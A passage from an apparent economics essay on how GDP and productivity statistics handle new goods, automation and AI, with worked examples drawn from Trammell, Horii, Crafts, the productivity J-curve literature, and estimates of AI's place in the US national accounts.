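In another example, from Trammell's August 2026 essay, people at first have only food, whose quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and once there are a fair number of performances, their quantity grows by 1% a year. Utility from each good has an upper limit. A simple version of the function is

u(c) = ū − 1/(c + 1/ū)

where c is the quantity and ū the limit. Total utility is the sum for the two goods, so the new good raises the highest level of well-being anyone can reach.

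When both quantities are large, spending on each good is roughly proportional to 1/c. Food becomes plentiful faster than quartets do, so spending on food relative to quartets falls by about 4% a year. The table starts in the year when people spend the same amount on food and quartets, with real GDP in both economies set to 1 for that year.

| Years later | Food's share of spending, % | Real growth, % a year | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP with food only |
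|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 27 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 12 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 148 |

Both economies have the same amount of food, but the one that also has music ends up with a small fraction of the other's real GDP. If its quartets later disbanded, its real GDP would fall further. The two economies would then have exactly the same goods but different real GDPs, which is another case of path dependence.

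In Trammell and Jones's version of the example, workers can make food or perform music. The economy that knows about quartets has lower real GDP, even though it can produce everything the other economy can, and more. As they point out, the usual defence that GDP measures production, not welfare, therefore fails here.

### When every good eventually becomes free

The slow good in these examples holds growth down forever. Trammell also has a model in which no good stays scarce. Goods lie along an endless line, and good n becomes free at time n. At any earlier time t, its price is proportional to the time remaining, i = n − t. Consuming a quantity x of any good gives utility 1 − e⁻ˣ, which never exceeds 1.

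People take as much as they like of every free good and divide their budget among the others so that the marginal utility of each, e⁻ˣ, is proportional to its price. With the budget in the essay, they buy x = −ln i of each good that is less than a year from becoming free, and none of the goods further away. A good's weight, its share of spending per unit of the line, is −4i ln i.

| Years until the good is free | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth of quantity, % a year | Weight × growth, % |
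|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171 | 400 |

As a good comes close to being free, its quantity grows extremely fast, but its weight shrinks just enough to keep total growth at 400% a year. That figure is arbitrary, since the model would give 4% a year if goods took a century instead of a year to go from unaffordable to free.

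Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want, so production of that book has already exploded, but readers spend their money on new books. He tentatively suggests that something similar explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since population growth slowed. Before then, economies grew mainly by supporting more people at about the same standard of living. He also cites James Bessen's finding that several major categories of goods first gained and then lost share as they became abundant.

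### Comparing countries is easier than comparing futures

Real GDP usually matches common sense about prosperity. People in countries with a higher GDP generally live better, and most countries are more prosperous now than a century ago. Trammell accepts this, but argues that real GDP is little help in judging which of several possible futures would be best.

Suppose that inventors could create a series of goods, the first growing by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3%, and so on. If they stop after n goods, long-run growth is 5/n% a year. An economy that stops at the first good therefore grows by 5% a year, while one that invents ten grows by only 0.5%, even though people are better off with all ten.

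Even in this extreme case, the familiar comparisons between GDP and well-being would hold. At any date, the country with the higher GDP could afford more of the goods then available. If bad weather cut all output by 10% in some years, people would be worse off in those years. Over the centuries, GDP and well-being would rise together. Someone could check GDP against well-being in all these ways, find that they agree very well, and still be wrong to prefer the future with the fastest growth.

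The list assumes that output of later inventions grows more slowly, which is often false. Computer chips are newer than concerts, but their output has grown far faster. Trammell gives two reasons why a wider range of goods might still slow growth. First, a fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among more goods, so each good improves more slowly. Second, if producers learn mainly by producing, a good that is still expensive and rare may improve slowly at first.

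Trammell thinks growth after full automation could still be fast. If robots can make everything, including more robots, and the economy invests a share s of its output, the number of robots grows at a rate of s times the number each can build in a year. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so the physical limit on this rate may be very high. Trammell finds this argument powerful but gives even odds that growth will peak at no more than about ten times its present rate. That estimate includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will hold growth back permanently.

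### Horii's steady stream of new goods

Horii (2023) argues in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that steady growth in real GDP does not require anything in the economy to grow exponentially. In this theory, measured growth can stay constant for ever if new goods keep arriving at a constant rate, each becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend only a limited amount on very old goods.

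Let p and x be the quality-adjusted price and quantity of a good over its life. Long-run growth is then

g = total of (quantity × fall in price) / total spending on the good

where both totals cover the good's whole life. Suppose, for example, that each good sells 10 units a year for 20 years while its price falls steadily from $100 to $60. The falls in price save buyers 10 × $40 = $400, and they spend 10 × $80 × 20 = $16,000. Growth is 400/16,000, or 2.5% a year.

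Each year in this economy, a new good that sells for $100 replaces an old one that sells for $60. These replacements double real GDP every 28 years, even though people always have 20 goods and 10 units of each. People gain if the higher price reflects a better product. But Horii shows that when newer goods appeal only because they are new, measured growth can continue while utility stays constant.

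Horii also builds a full model with researchers and firms. In its numerical example, productivity in making a good rises by 4% a year when the good is brand new and more slowly as it ages, while GDP grows by 2% a year, about the American rate. But the example also implies that half of all spending goes to technologies more than 250 years old, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it explains American growth.

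If research in the model becomes 10% more productive, 10% more new goods arrive each year once the economy has adjusted. Measured growth rises for a while and then returns to its old rate, because the stock of existing goods is also 10% larger. Two futures could therefore have the same long-run growth rate even though people in one get new goods faster.

### Is this the Baumol effect again?

In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that the example was "still basically Baumol", the shift of spending towards slow-growing industries. Riedel changed the example so that good 2 had always been available but nobody wanted it until they had enough of good 1. Growth still fell once people started buying good 2, even though nothing new had been invented or automated. On this view, the result comes from the utility function, and there is no reason to expect AI to trigger such a shift when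 earlier technologies did not.

Trammell accepted the term "Baumol effect", but pointed out that economists usually apply it to work that machines cannot do, so critics can reply that AI will eventually do that work too. But in his example, machines already do everything, and growth is still slow. He also thought that the timing need not be a coincidence, since the same advance could automate the production of old goods and make new ones possible.

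Riedel is right that the result depends heavily on the utility function. If utility from good 2 were ln(1 + x₂) instead of x₂, each extra unit of good 2 would also add less utility than the last, and each good would take about half of spending. GDP would then grow by about 51% a year after year 14, instead of 1.5%. In the other direction, Trammell notes that growth would fall to zero if utility from good 1 had an upper limit. The example therefore proves that full automation does not guarantee fast measured growth, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rate. Trammell said he would be surprised if the new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation, and new goods that grew faster than average would add to that boost.

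*Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield 2023) models economies in which people move on to higher-ranked goods as they become richer, and producers cut the cost of whatever sells most. If two such economies differ in income inequality, the more unequal one has lower measured growth because its spending is spread over a wider range of goods. Welfare still improves at the same rate in both, although Oberfield acknowledges that this result holds only for one family of utility functions.

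### Evidence on the size of the effect

Jaravel and Lashkari (2023) measured part of the problem for the United States in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, combining price data with surveys of what households at each income level bought. From 1955 to 2019, prices rose by about 700% for the richest households and 875% for the poorest. When they allowed for how spending changes with income and valued consumption at 2019 prices, the estimate of average growth in consumption per household fell from 2.07% to 1.89% a year.

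At 1955 prices, the correction would have raised growth instead. The two results are consistent, because the amount of money that would have made people equally well off depends on which year's prices are used. A gap of 0.18 percentage points is small beside the gaps in Trammell's examples, but it comes from a period of gradual change. The price data also come largely from the official consumer price index, which misses much of the value of new goods.

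Darougheh and co-authors find in a draft paper that the usual measures understated American real wage growth between 1984 and 2019 by 8–34%, depending on income. Their correction includes the value of leisure as well as changes in spending patterns, so only part of it is relevant to Trammell's argument.

Interest rates might reveal how fast the range of goods is growing. In the talk about new products, Trammell reasons that people save more if they expect to have better things to buy later. In his model,

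interest rate = impatience + η × (growth of consumption − growth of variety)

where η measures how quickly extra spending on a fixed range of goods loses its value. If impatience is 1%, η is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the interest rate should be 5% when variety is constant. An actual rate of 3% would imply that variety grows by 1% a year. However, η is hard to measure, and people might also save more because they grow used to comfort or want to keep up with their neighbours.

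The most direct evidence would be output, prices and spending for individual goods, grouped by when each good first went on sale. If newer goods gained share of spending while their output grew more slowly than older goods' output, they would be pulling total growth down. In Trammell's 2025 example, statisticians who looked only at goods that existed before automation would see growth of 100% a year, against 1.5% for the whole economy. Statisticians could then check whether the slow-growing goods still needed human workers, because incomplete automation could explain the slow growth only if they did.

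## Dividing growth between capital, labour and productivity

Statisticians divide real output growth between capital, labour and total factor productivity (TFP). The gains from a new technology can appear under any of these headings, depending on who owns it and how well the price indexes track its improvement. Two economies that gained equally from AI could therefore have very different measured TFP growth.

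Suppose a law firm's output grows by 3% in a year while its staff, hours and offices stay the same. Software makes up 10% of its costs, and this year's version does 20% more work for the same price. The software contributes 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points of the firm's growth.

| How the accounts record the software | Capital, points | Purchased services, points | TFP, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm owns it | 2 | 0 | 1 |
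| The firm subscribes to it | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The firm owns it, but the price index misses the improvement | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In accounts for the whole economy, purchased services cancel out, because the law firm's purchase is the software company's sale. How the 2 points from a subscription are classified then depends on the software company's inputs. If the company needed 20% more computers and staff to provide the better service, the 2 points count as growth in capital and labour. If it needed nothing extra, they count as TFP growth. If these two companies were the whole economy, TFP would grow by 1% in the first case and 3% in the second.

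This matters for AI because many companies rent it. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often record AI subscriptions as running costs rather than assets.

### Steam's small contribution before 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. The paper counts additional steam power as capital and cheaper steam power as TFP.

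Crafts calculated steam's contribution through capital by multiplying its share of national income by the growth of horsepower per worker. Between 1800 and 1830, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and steam engines accounted for 0.4% of income, so the contribution was 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. He calculated steam's contribution through TFP from how much users saved as steam power became cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, the total saving was 1.84% of GDP, or 0.05 points a year over forty years.

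| Contribution to British labour productivity growth, points a year | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to growth peaked about a century after Watt's patent. His engine burned two and a half times as much coal per horsepower as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and water power remained cheaper for many uses. In 1830, steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock.

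The railways also show how a technology's contribution to growth can shift from capital to TFP as the technology matures. In 1830–50, while Britain was building its main lines, capital accounted for 0.14 of the 0.16 percentage points that railways added to growth. In the next twenty years, TFP accounted for more than half of their contribution, as better engines, track and signalling allowed heavier use of the network.

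Crafts did not measure spillovers, such as the benefits factories gained from clustering in cities once they no longer needed a river for power. He argues that these were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards. His figures also do not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because investors would then have put their money into something else.

### Solow's paradox and the revival of the 1990s

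In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Triplett (1999) reviewed seven explanations for this in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. One was that computers were common in industries such as finance and insurance, where output is hard to define. Another was that their benefits would arrive after a long delay, as electricity's had. The simplest was that computers were still a small part of the economy.

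In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting to measure the size of the puzzle. They found no puzzle, because computers were too small a part of the capital stock to have contributed much to growth by the early 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they recalled that their earlier work had found "just unrealistic expectations".

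To weight computers in the growth equation, Oliner and Sichel estimated their share of income:

income share = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of computers / total income

For personal computers in 1997, the three rates were about 4%, 30% and 34%, so a computer had to earn 68% of its value in a year to be as good an investment as a building. If computers were worth 1% of a year's output, their income share would still be only 0.68%. If their number, adjusted for quality, grew by 35% a year, they would add 0.24 percentage points to annual growth. Computer hardware actually contributed about a quarter of a percentage point a year in 1974–95.

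Then growth picked up. The table below uses Oliner and Sichel's revised estimates, as reproduced by Crafts. In the table, information technology (IT) includes software and communication equipment.

| US labour productivity growth, points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
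| TFP in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| All other TFP | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Between the last two periods, total growth rose by 0.89 points and the two IT rows together rose by 0.92, so they account for the whole revival. Oliner and Sichel had attributed about two-thirds of the revival to IT in their first estimate, which used data up to 1999.

Better chips raised TFP in the companies that made computers and increased capital in the companies that bought them. A country that imported all its computers would have had only the gain in capital, so its TFP figures could have looked stagnant throughout the computer revolution. Oliner and Sichel call the framework's explanation of growth "superficial" because it records the accumulation of computers but does not model the technical progress that made them worth buying.

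By this method, computers added more to annual growth than steam ever had, even in the years when Solow saw no sign of them in the productivity statistics. IT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90, while steam contributed at most 0.38 in any period. Statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality more thoroughly than they could adjust the prices of steam engines, but Crafts roughly estimates that this explains less than 0.2 points of the gap.

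### The productivity J-curve

A company that adopts a technology as broad as electricity or AI usually has to retrain its staff and reorganise their work. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, treat this effort as an investment that the national accounts mostly leave out. While employees build the new system, they produce less for sale, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later the system raises sales, and because no measured input explains the increase, measured TFP growth is too high. A graph of the error first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

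For one type of capital, their equation is

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × i × (growth of investment − growth of capital stock)

where m is the unmeasured spending that goes with each dollar of measured investment, and i is measured investment as a share of output. The two growth rates appear because the accounts miss both some output (the new training) and some input (the results of past training). When investment grows faster than the stock, the missing output matters more. In the following example, true TFP growth is 1.5% a year throughout.

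| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured spending per dollar of investment (m) | $2 | $2 |
| Measured investment as % of output (i) | 2 | 4 |
| Growth of investment, % a year | 30 | 2 |
| Growth of capital stock, % a year | 10 | 12 |
| True minus measured TFP growth, points | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Measured TFP growth, % a year | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Measured TFP growth more than triples, although true TFP growth stays constant. If investment and the capital stock eventually grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms still spend just as much on training.

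Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated m from stock prices. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its unrecorded assets. An extra dollar of research and development capital was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of extra market value, depending on the controls. In a revised version, they calculated that by the end of 2017, American TFP was 15.9% higher than the official level, mostly because of investment related to software. The effect of AI was still small.

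Stock prices are a doubtful measure of hidden investment, because a company can also be valuable if it has little competition or if investors are too optimistic. The method would then count expected profits as training and reorganisation. Bounfour and colleagues applied it to listed companies in five countries for 2006–2020. They found that hidden investment lowered measured American TFP growth by up to 1.6 points, but had much less effect in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Where a country's estimate was implausibly low, they replaced it with the average for all five, which makes the contrast between America and the other countries less certain.

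*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of American factories for 2017 and 2021 instead of stock market data. At first, factories that used more AI had lower TFP, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. The estimated loss was about 44% for factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills. Early adopters that survived grew faster later on average, but this overstates the recovery because it leaves out factories that closed.

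McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip to real disruption and not just to missing data. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, and older factories abandoned management practices that had worked well, which explains about half of those factories' loss. This matters for growth accounting because time spent on training is an investment that statisticians could add back to output, but they can't add back output lost because a factory's staff no longer knew how to run the production line.

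Some recent evidence shows early productivity gains from AI. Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at companies that invested more in AI, according to Long's (2026) summary in *Fact of the Week*. Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organisation capital, the knowledge a company builds up about how to do its own work. If statisticians counted this knowledge as an asset, some of the gain would move from TFP to capital.

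By February 2026, economists were debating whether the United States had already left the J-curve's dip, as Ma (2026) reported. Erik Brynjolfsson thought it had, and estimated productivity growth of about 2.7% for 2025. The Decoder cautioned that heavy spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth in GDP. This spending also complicates the J-curve explanation, because in the equation measured TFP growth becomes too high only when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock. If AI investment was still growing faster than the stock in 2025, the official figures were still too low. If its growth had already fallen below that of the stock, part of the measured improvement was not real.

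### When better technology first reduces work

Better technology can also reduce the use of labour and capital for a year or so, even without any retraining. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, estimated technical progress in 29 American industries from 1949 to 1996. They corrected TFP for market power, returns to scale and changes in how intensively firms used their staff and machines. They could not observe effort, so they inferred it from hours per worker, reasoning that a busy firm makes its employees work longer and harder.

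The table shows how a 1% improvement in technology changed growth in the same year and the two years after.

| Change in growth, points | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| Hours worked | −0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Intensity of use of staff and machines | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Business investment | −1.07 | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Measured TFP | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

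Their preferred explanation is that firms are slow to change their prices. If a firm can make its product more cheaply but does not cut the price, it sells about as much as before and needs fewer hours of work to make it, until prices fall and sales rise. A study of Italian firms supports this, since only those that rarely changed their prices reduced their inputs when technology improved. But some other studies of American data, using different methods, found that hours rise at once.

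Output in the table stays level at first, but it can also fall, depending on what improves. Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2010) found in *Sector-Specific Technical Change* that better technology for making investment goods sharply reduced output, hours and investment, while better technology for making consumer goods raised activity. Industrial robots are investment goods, so a breakthrough in making them might first appear in the accounts as a downturn.

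In the first year, measured TFP captures less than half of the improvement because machines stand idle and staff work less intensively, so an analyst who looked only at that year would greatly underestimate the new technology. But these estimates describe the small improvements of ordinary decades, and nobody knows whether measured TFP would catch up as quickly after a very large one.

### When machines make everything

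Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, describes an economy in which firms give a task to machines when machines can do it more cheaply. Let f be the fraction of tasks that machines do. In the simplest version of the model, f is also capital's share of income. Differentiating the model's production function shows how much automation adds to measured TFP growth:

TFP growth from automation = rise in f × ln(cost of human work / cost of machine work)

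If machines can do a task at a third of the human cost and f rises from 0.40 to 0.41, TFP grows by 0.01 × ln 3, or 1.1%. If machines are only slightly cheaper, automation adds almost nothing to TFP, even if it replaces many people.

This source of TFP growth ends when machines do every task, including making more machines. Labour then no longer limits production, and output is

Y = AK

where A is the yearly output of one unit of machines. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, then

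yearly increase in K = sY − δK = (sA − δ)K

Capital therefore grows at the rate sA − δ, and as long as A is constant, so does output. Since capital now receives all income, its weight in the growth-accounting equation is 1:

TFP growth = (sA − δ) − 1 × (sA − δ) = 0

Latham-Proença takes the growth rate under full automation from an example by Korinek and Suh. In the example, A (output per unit of capital) is 0.5, the economy invests 56% of its output, and 10% of capital wears out each year. Output grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18% a year and doubles about every four years, yet measured TFP growth is zero. Measured TFP grew faster in the American economy of 2025, when output grew by only 2.6%.

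Technology can matter in this economy even when TFP growth is zero. If an invention raised A by 10%, from 0.5 to 0.55, TFP would jump by 10% once and then stop growing. Output growth would rise permanently from 18% to 20.8%, but the accounts would attribute all the growth in later years to capital. The economy could also grow faster without any invention if it invested more.

The result also depends on accurate data about machines. Underestimating capital growth by 5 percentage points adds 1.75 points to measured TFP growth when capital's share is 0.35, and the full 5 points when its share is 1. If the price index missed rapid improvements in robots, the accounts would therefore show rapid TFP growth even if true TFP growth were zero. If land, energy or raw materials became scarce, each additional machine would raise output by less, so output would no longer be proportional to K.

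Labour productivity becomes meaningless in the same economy. If output grows by 18% while hours fall by half, output per hour rises by 1.18 / 0.5 − 1 = 136%. If output did not grow at all, output per hour would still double. As hours approach zero, the ratio rises without limit, and at zero it is undefined. When hours are close to zero, small changes in employment would change the ratio greatly. If only two people had paid jobs and a third took one with the same hours, output per hour would fall by a third, even though the machines made as much as before.

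### Checks when income shares move quickly

Income shares would change a great deal on the way to full automation. Suppose that in one year output grows by 10%, capital grows by 20%, hours worked fall by 5%, and capital's share of income rises from 0.35 to 0.55.

| Shares used | Capital's contribution | Labour's contribution | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 7.0 | −3.25 | 6.25 |
| Average | 9.0 | −2.75 | 3.75 |
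| New | 11.0 | −2.25 | 1.25 |

The highest and lowest results differ by the change in capital's share multiplied by the gap between capital and labour growth, here 0.20 × 25 = 5 points. The official method uses the average, but 3.75% is only reliable if shares and inputs changed steadily through the year. An analyst facing figures like these should check several things:

- **Timing.** Recalculate TFP growth with the old and new shares. If the results are far apart, divide the year into shorter periods and use the shares for each.
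- **Profits.** Find out whether capital's share rose because machines do more of the work or because firms have more market power. Basu and colleagues weight inputs by their share of costs, which leaves out pure profit. If a firm has sales of $100 and pays $50 for labour and $30 for capital, capital's weight is 30/80, or 0.375. Counting the $20 of profit as income from capital would raise it to 0.5.
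- **Idle capacity.** Look at hours per worker and how long machines run each day. Otherwise a temporary fall in use will look like a decline in technology.
- **Hidden investment.** Recalculate with several values of m, and adjust capital's weight as well. If labour receives 60% of measured output and hidden investment equals 5% of it, the J-curve model gives capital a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.40.
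- **Ownership.** Follow the technology through the accounts of both its supplier and its users. A switch from buying software to renting it can move growth between headings even if everyone works exactly as before.
- **Quality of machines.** Test how TFP growth changes if the price index for new equipment is wrong by a few points, since this error matters more as capital's share rises.
- **Hours.** When hours fall sharply, report the growth of output, capital and hours separately, because a large rise in output per hour may mean only that fewer people are working.

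## A worked case: AI in the United States accounts

The American national accounts have no entry for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's detailed tables list three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but they group AI chips, models and subscriptions with older products in broad categories. To find out what AI adds to GDP, economists have to start with how the accounts treat each kind of purchase.

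### Where a dollar of AI spending ends up

The table shows how $100 of spending affects nominal GDP, assuming American suppliers import nothing themselves. It draws on *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by economists at the Bank of Italy.

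| What the $100 pays for | Treatment in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company imports a server | Investment, minus imports | $0 |
| A cloud company has an American builder put up a data centre | Investment in structures | $100 |
| An AI company rents American computers to train a model | Investment in research and development | $100 |
| A phone company orders custom AI software | Investment in software | $100 |
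| A law firm subscribes to a chatbot | Intermediate input | $0 |
| A household subscribes to the same chatbot | Consumption | $100 |
| A foreign firm rents computers in an American data centre | Exports | $100 |
| Nobody pays, because the chatbot is free | None | $0 |

Imports do not reduce GDP. Statisticians subtract the server because it is already in the investment figure, although people abroad made it.

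The law firm's subscription adds nothing directly to GDP because its cost is already part of the price of legal services. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software designer who pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI coding tool and sells the finished program for $100. The AI company's value added is $25 and the designer's is $75, so GDP is $100, the same as if the designer had written the program without AI. If the tool let the same staff write two such programs and sell both at the old price, GDP would be $200, but the extra $100 would appear as the designer's output and nothing would link it to AI.

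A company can also build its own AI. In another of the paper's examples, a phone company's staff do $50 of research and then write $50 of software, and both count as investment. But much of the work of adopting AI is neither research nor software. *Counting AI*, an essay from the American think tank Brookings, lists curated data, prompt libraries, internal tests and new office routines, most of which the accounts treat as running costs. Spending treated this way is the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve. The treatment of data may change, since the 2025 System of National Accounts recommends counting data that firms produce for their own use as an asset (Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner, 2026, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*).

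BEA could gather all these pieces in a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures like those it already publishes for tourism and the digital economy. The main obstacle is data. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and the government's survey of business research first asked about AI in 2019 but has not asked consistently since. In June 2026, BEA director Arora (2026) promised experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy before the end of the year.

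### Why the building boom adds so little

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Many commentators concluded that AI was sustaining the economy. But Furman warned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss.

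The 92% figure also doesn't subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imported technology from technology investment and find that the rest contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Before subtracting imports, the first-quarter contribution was more than one percentage point. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make them, and firms there and in Mexico assemble many of the servers.

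Subtracting imports may remove slightly too much from GDP. If an American chip designer earns a large profit on a server made in Taiwan and assembled in Mexico, that profit is partly a return on American research. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that GDP may be too low if the accounts do not record all such income as exports of services.

A larger problem is that adding up contributions cannot show what would have happened without the boom. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tries to answer that question with FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, use for forecasting. He starts with spending on data centres and their equipment, which had reached about 2.5% of GDP, and takes the part above its 2015–2022 trend. That part grew from mid-2024 to 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He assumes that 75% of it went on imports,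 which leaves

0.25 × 1.3% = 0.3% of GDP

of extra spending on American production. In the simulation, GDP is also about 0.3% higher than it would have been, so the knock-on effects roughly cancel. Builders spend their wages, but the central bank raises interest rates in response, which holds back housing and other investment. Adding the rise in share prices that came with the boom doubles the effect to 0.6%, because richer shareholders spend more.

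These are effects on the level of GDP after about two years, so the buildout alone raised annual growth by less than 0.2 percentage points. The result comes from one model and depends heavily on the import share. It also leaves out anything the data centres produce once running. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has already begun.

That later production could be large. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a busy data centre earns back its cost in about a year. They expect these sales to raise GDP quickly because they assume final users buy most of the output. If most buyers were instead American firms like the law firm in the table, the sales would add little to GDP until those firms produced more.

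### A separate account for the AI economy

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure what AI produces without waiting for it to appear in other industries' output. They calculate how many hours each type of chip ran from the power that American AI data centres use and the mix of chips inside them. They then multiply those hours by rental prices to get the value of AI computing, whether a company rents the chips or owns them. This includes the computing behind free chatbots, which revenue-based figures would leave out.

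They then assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users). Each half needs its own quality adjustment.

For inference, they track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token (a fragment of a word) fell 35-fold a year. But answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by a factor of 35 / 2.2 = 16, or 94%. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold in 2025, so quality-adjusted output rose about 39-fold. For training, they use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year. Physical computing also tripled, so training output grew almost ninefold.

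| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing, $ billion | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Growth in value, % | | 145 | 142 |
| Growth in physical computing, % | | 212 | 214 |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output, % | | 2,290 | 2,271 |
| Nominal "AI GDP", $ billion | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The last row treats the AI industry as an island trading with a mainland, the rest of the economy. Its GDP is the value of what it produces minus what it buys from the mainland. In 2025 it produced training worth $109.6 billion and AI services worth $164.4 billion, and bought $23.2 billion of electricity and labour. Its GDP was therefore $250.8 billion, close to the revenue of America's passenger airlines. The figure for services is 1.5 times the cost of inference computing, a markup that Korinek and McKelvey take from limited data on AI companies' margins. Adjusted for quality,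 the island's GDP grew by about 2,600% a year.

Even the headline growth of more than 2,000% depends on a choice of index formula. The 2,290% for 2024 is the simple average of 3,798% for inference and 782% for training. Since each has half of the spending, that average is a Laspeyres index. A Fisher index of the same two numbers gives

√(38.98 × 8.82) − 1 = 17.5, or about 1,750%

Growth of 1,750% is still extraordinary, but the gap of more than 500 percentage points comes only from the formula.

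### What this would add to real GDP

AI GDP was about 0.15% of American GDP in 2023, 0.35% in 2024 and 0.81% in 2025. If all AI output were final products, it would have contributed 0.15% × 2,600% = 3.9 percentage points to real growth in 2024, valued at 2023 prices. The other formulas give very different answers, as they did for brass.

| Contribution to real GDP growth if all AI output were final, points | 2024 | 2025 |
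|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (old prices) | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Paasche (new prices) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fisher | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Smooth path | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Korinek and McKelvey's own upper bound is 2 points for 2024 and 4 for 2025. It covers quality improvements in the AI that other industries use and assumes that all of these improvements pass into final output. It therefore differs slightly from the Fisher row. If prices and quantities changed steadily through each year, the smooth path would be more accurate, and even the upper bound would fall by more than half.

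The true omission is probably much smaller, mainly because businesses buy so much of what AI companies sell. Suppose BEA discovered that the AI used by law firms had become twice as good for the same money. The real output of AI companies would double, but so would the real AI input of law firms, and the two changes would cancel in GDP. Real GDP would rise only if legal services themselves were better or cheaper than BEA had measured. Even then, the gain in legal services would be smaller than the gain in AI, because getting 16 times as much AI for each dollar does not let a lawyer draft 16 times as many contracts.

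Model training is different because it counts as investment, so a better price index would raise real GDP directly. Training rose from about 0.15% of GDP in 2024 to 0.36% in 2025, which gives an average weight of 0.24% if the rise was steady. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, its quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of 3.7 over the same year. If the official price index for this investment did not fall at all, the growth missing from real GDP was about

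0.24% × ln 3.7 = 0.3 percentage points

This is a noticeable amount for one small activity, but far from 4 points.

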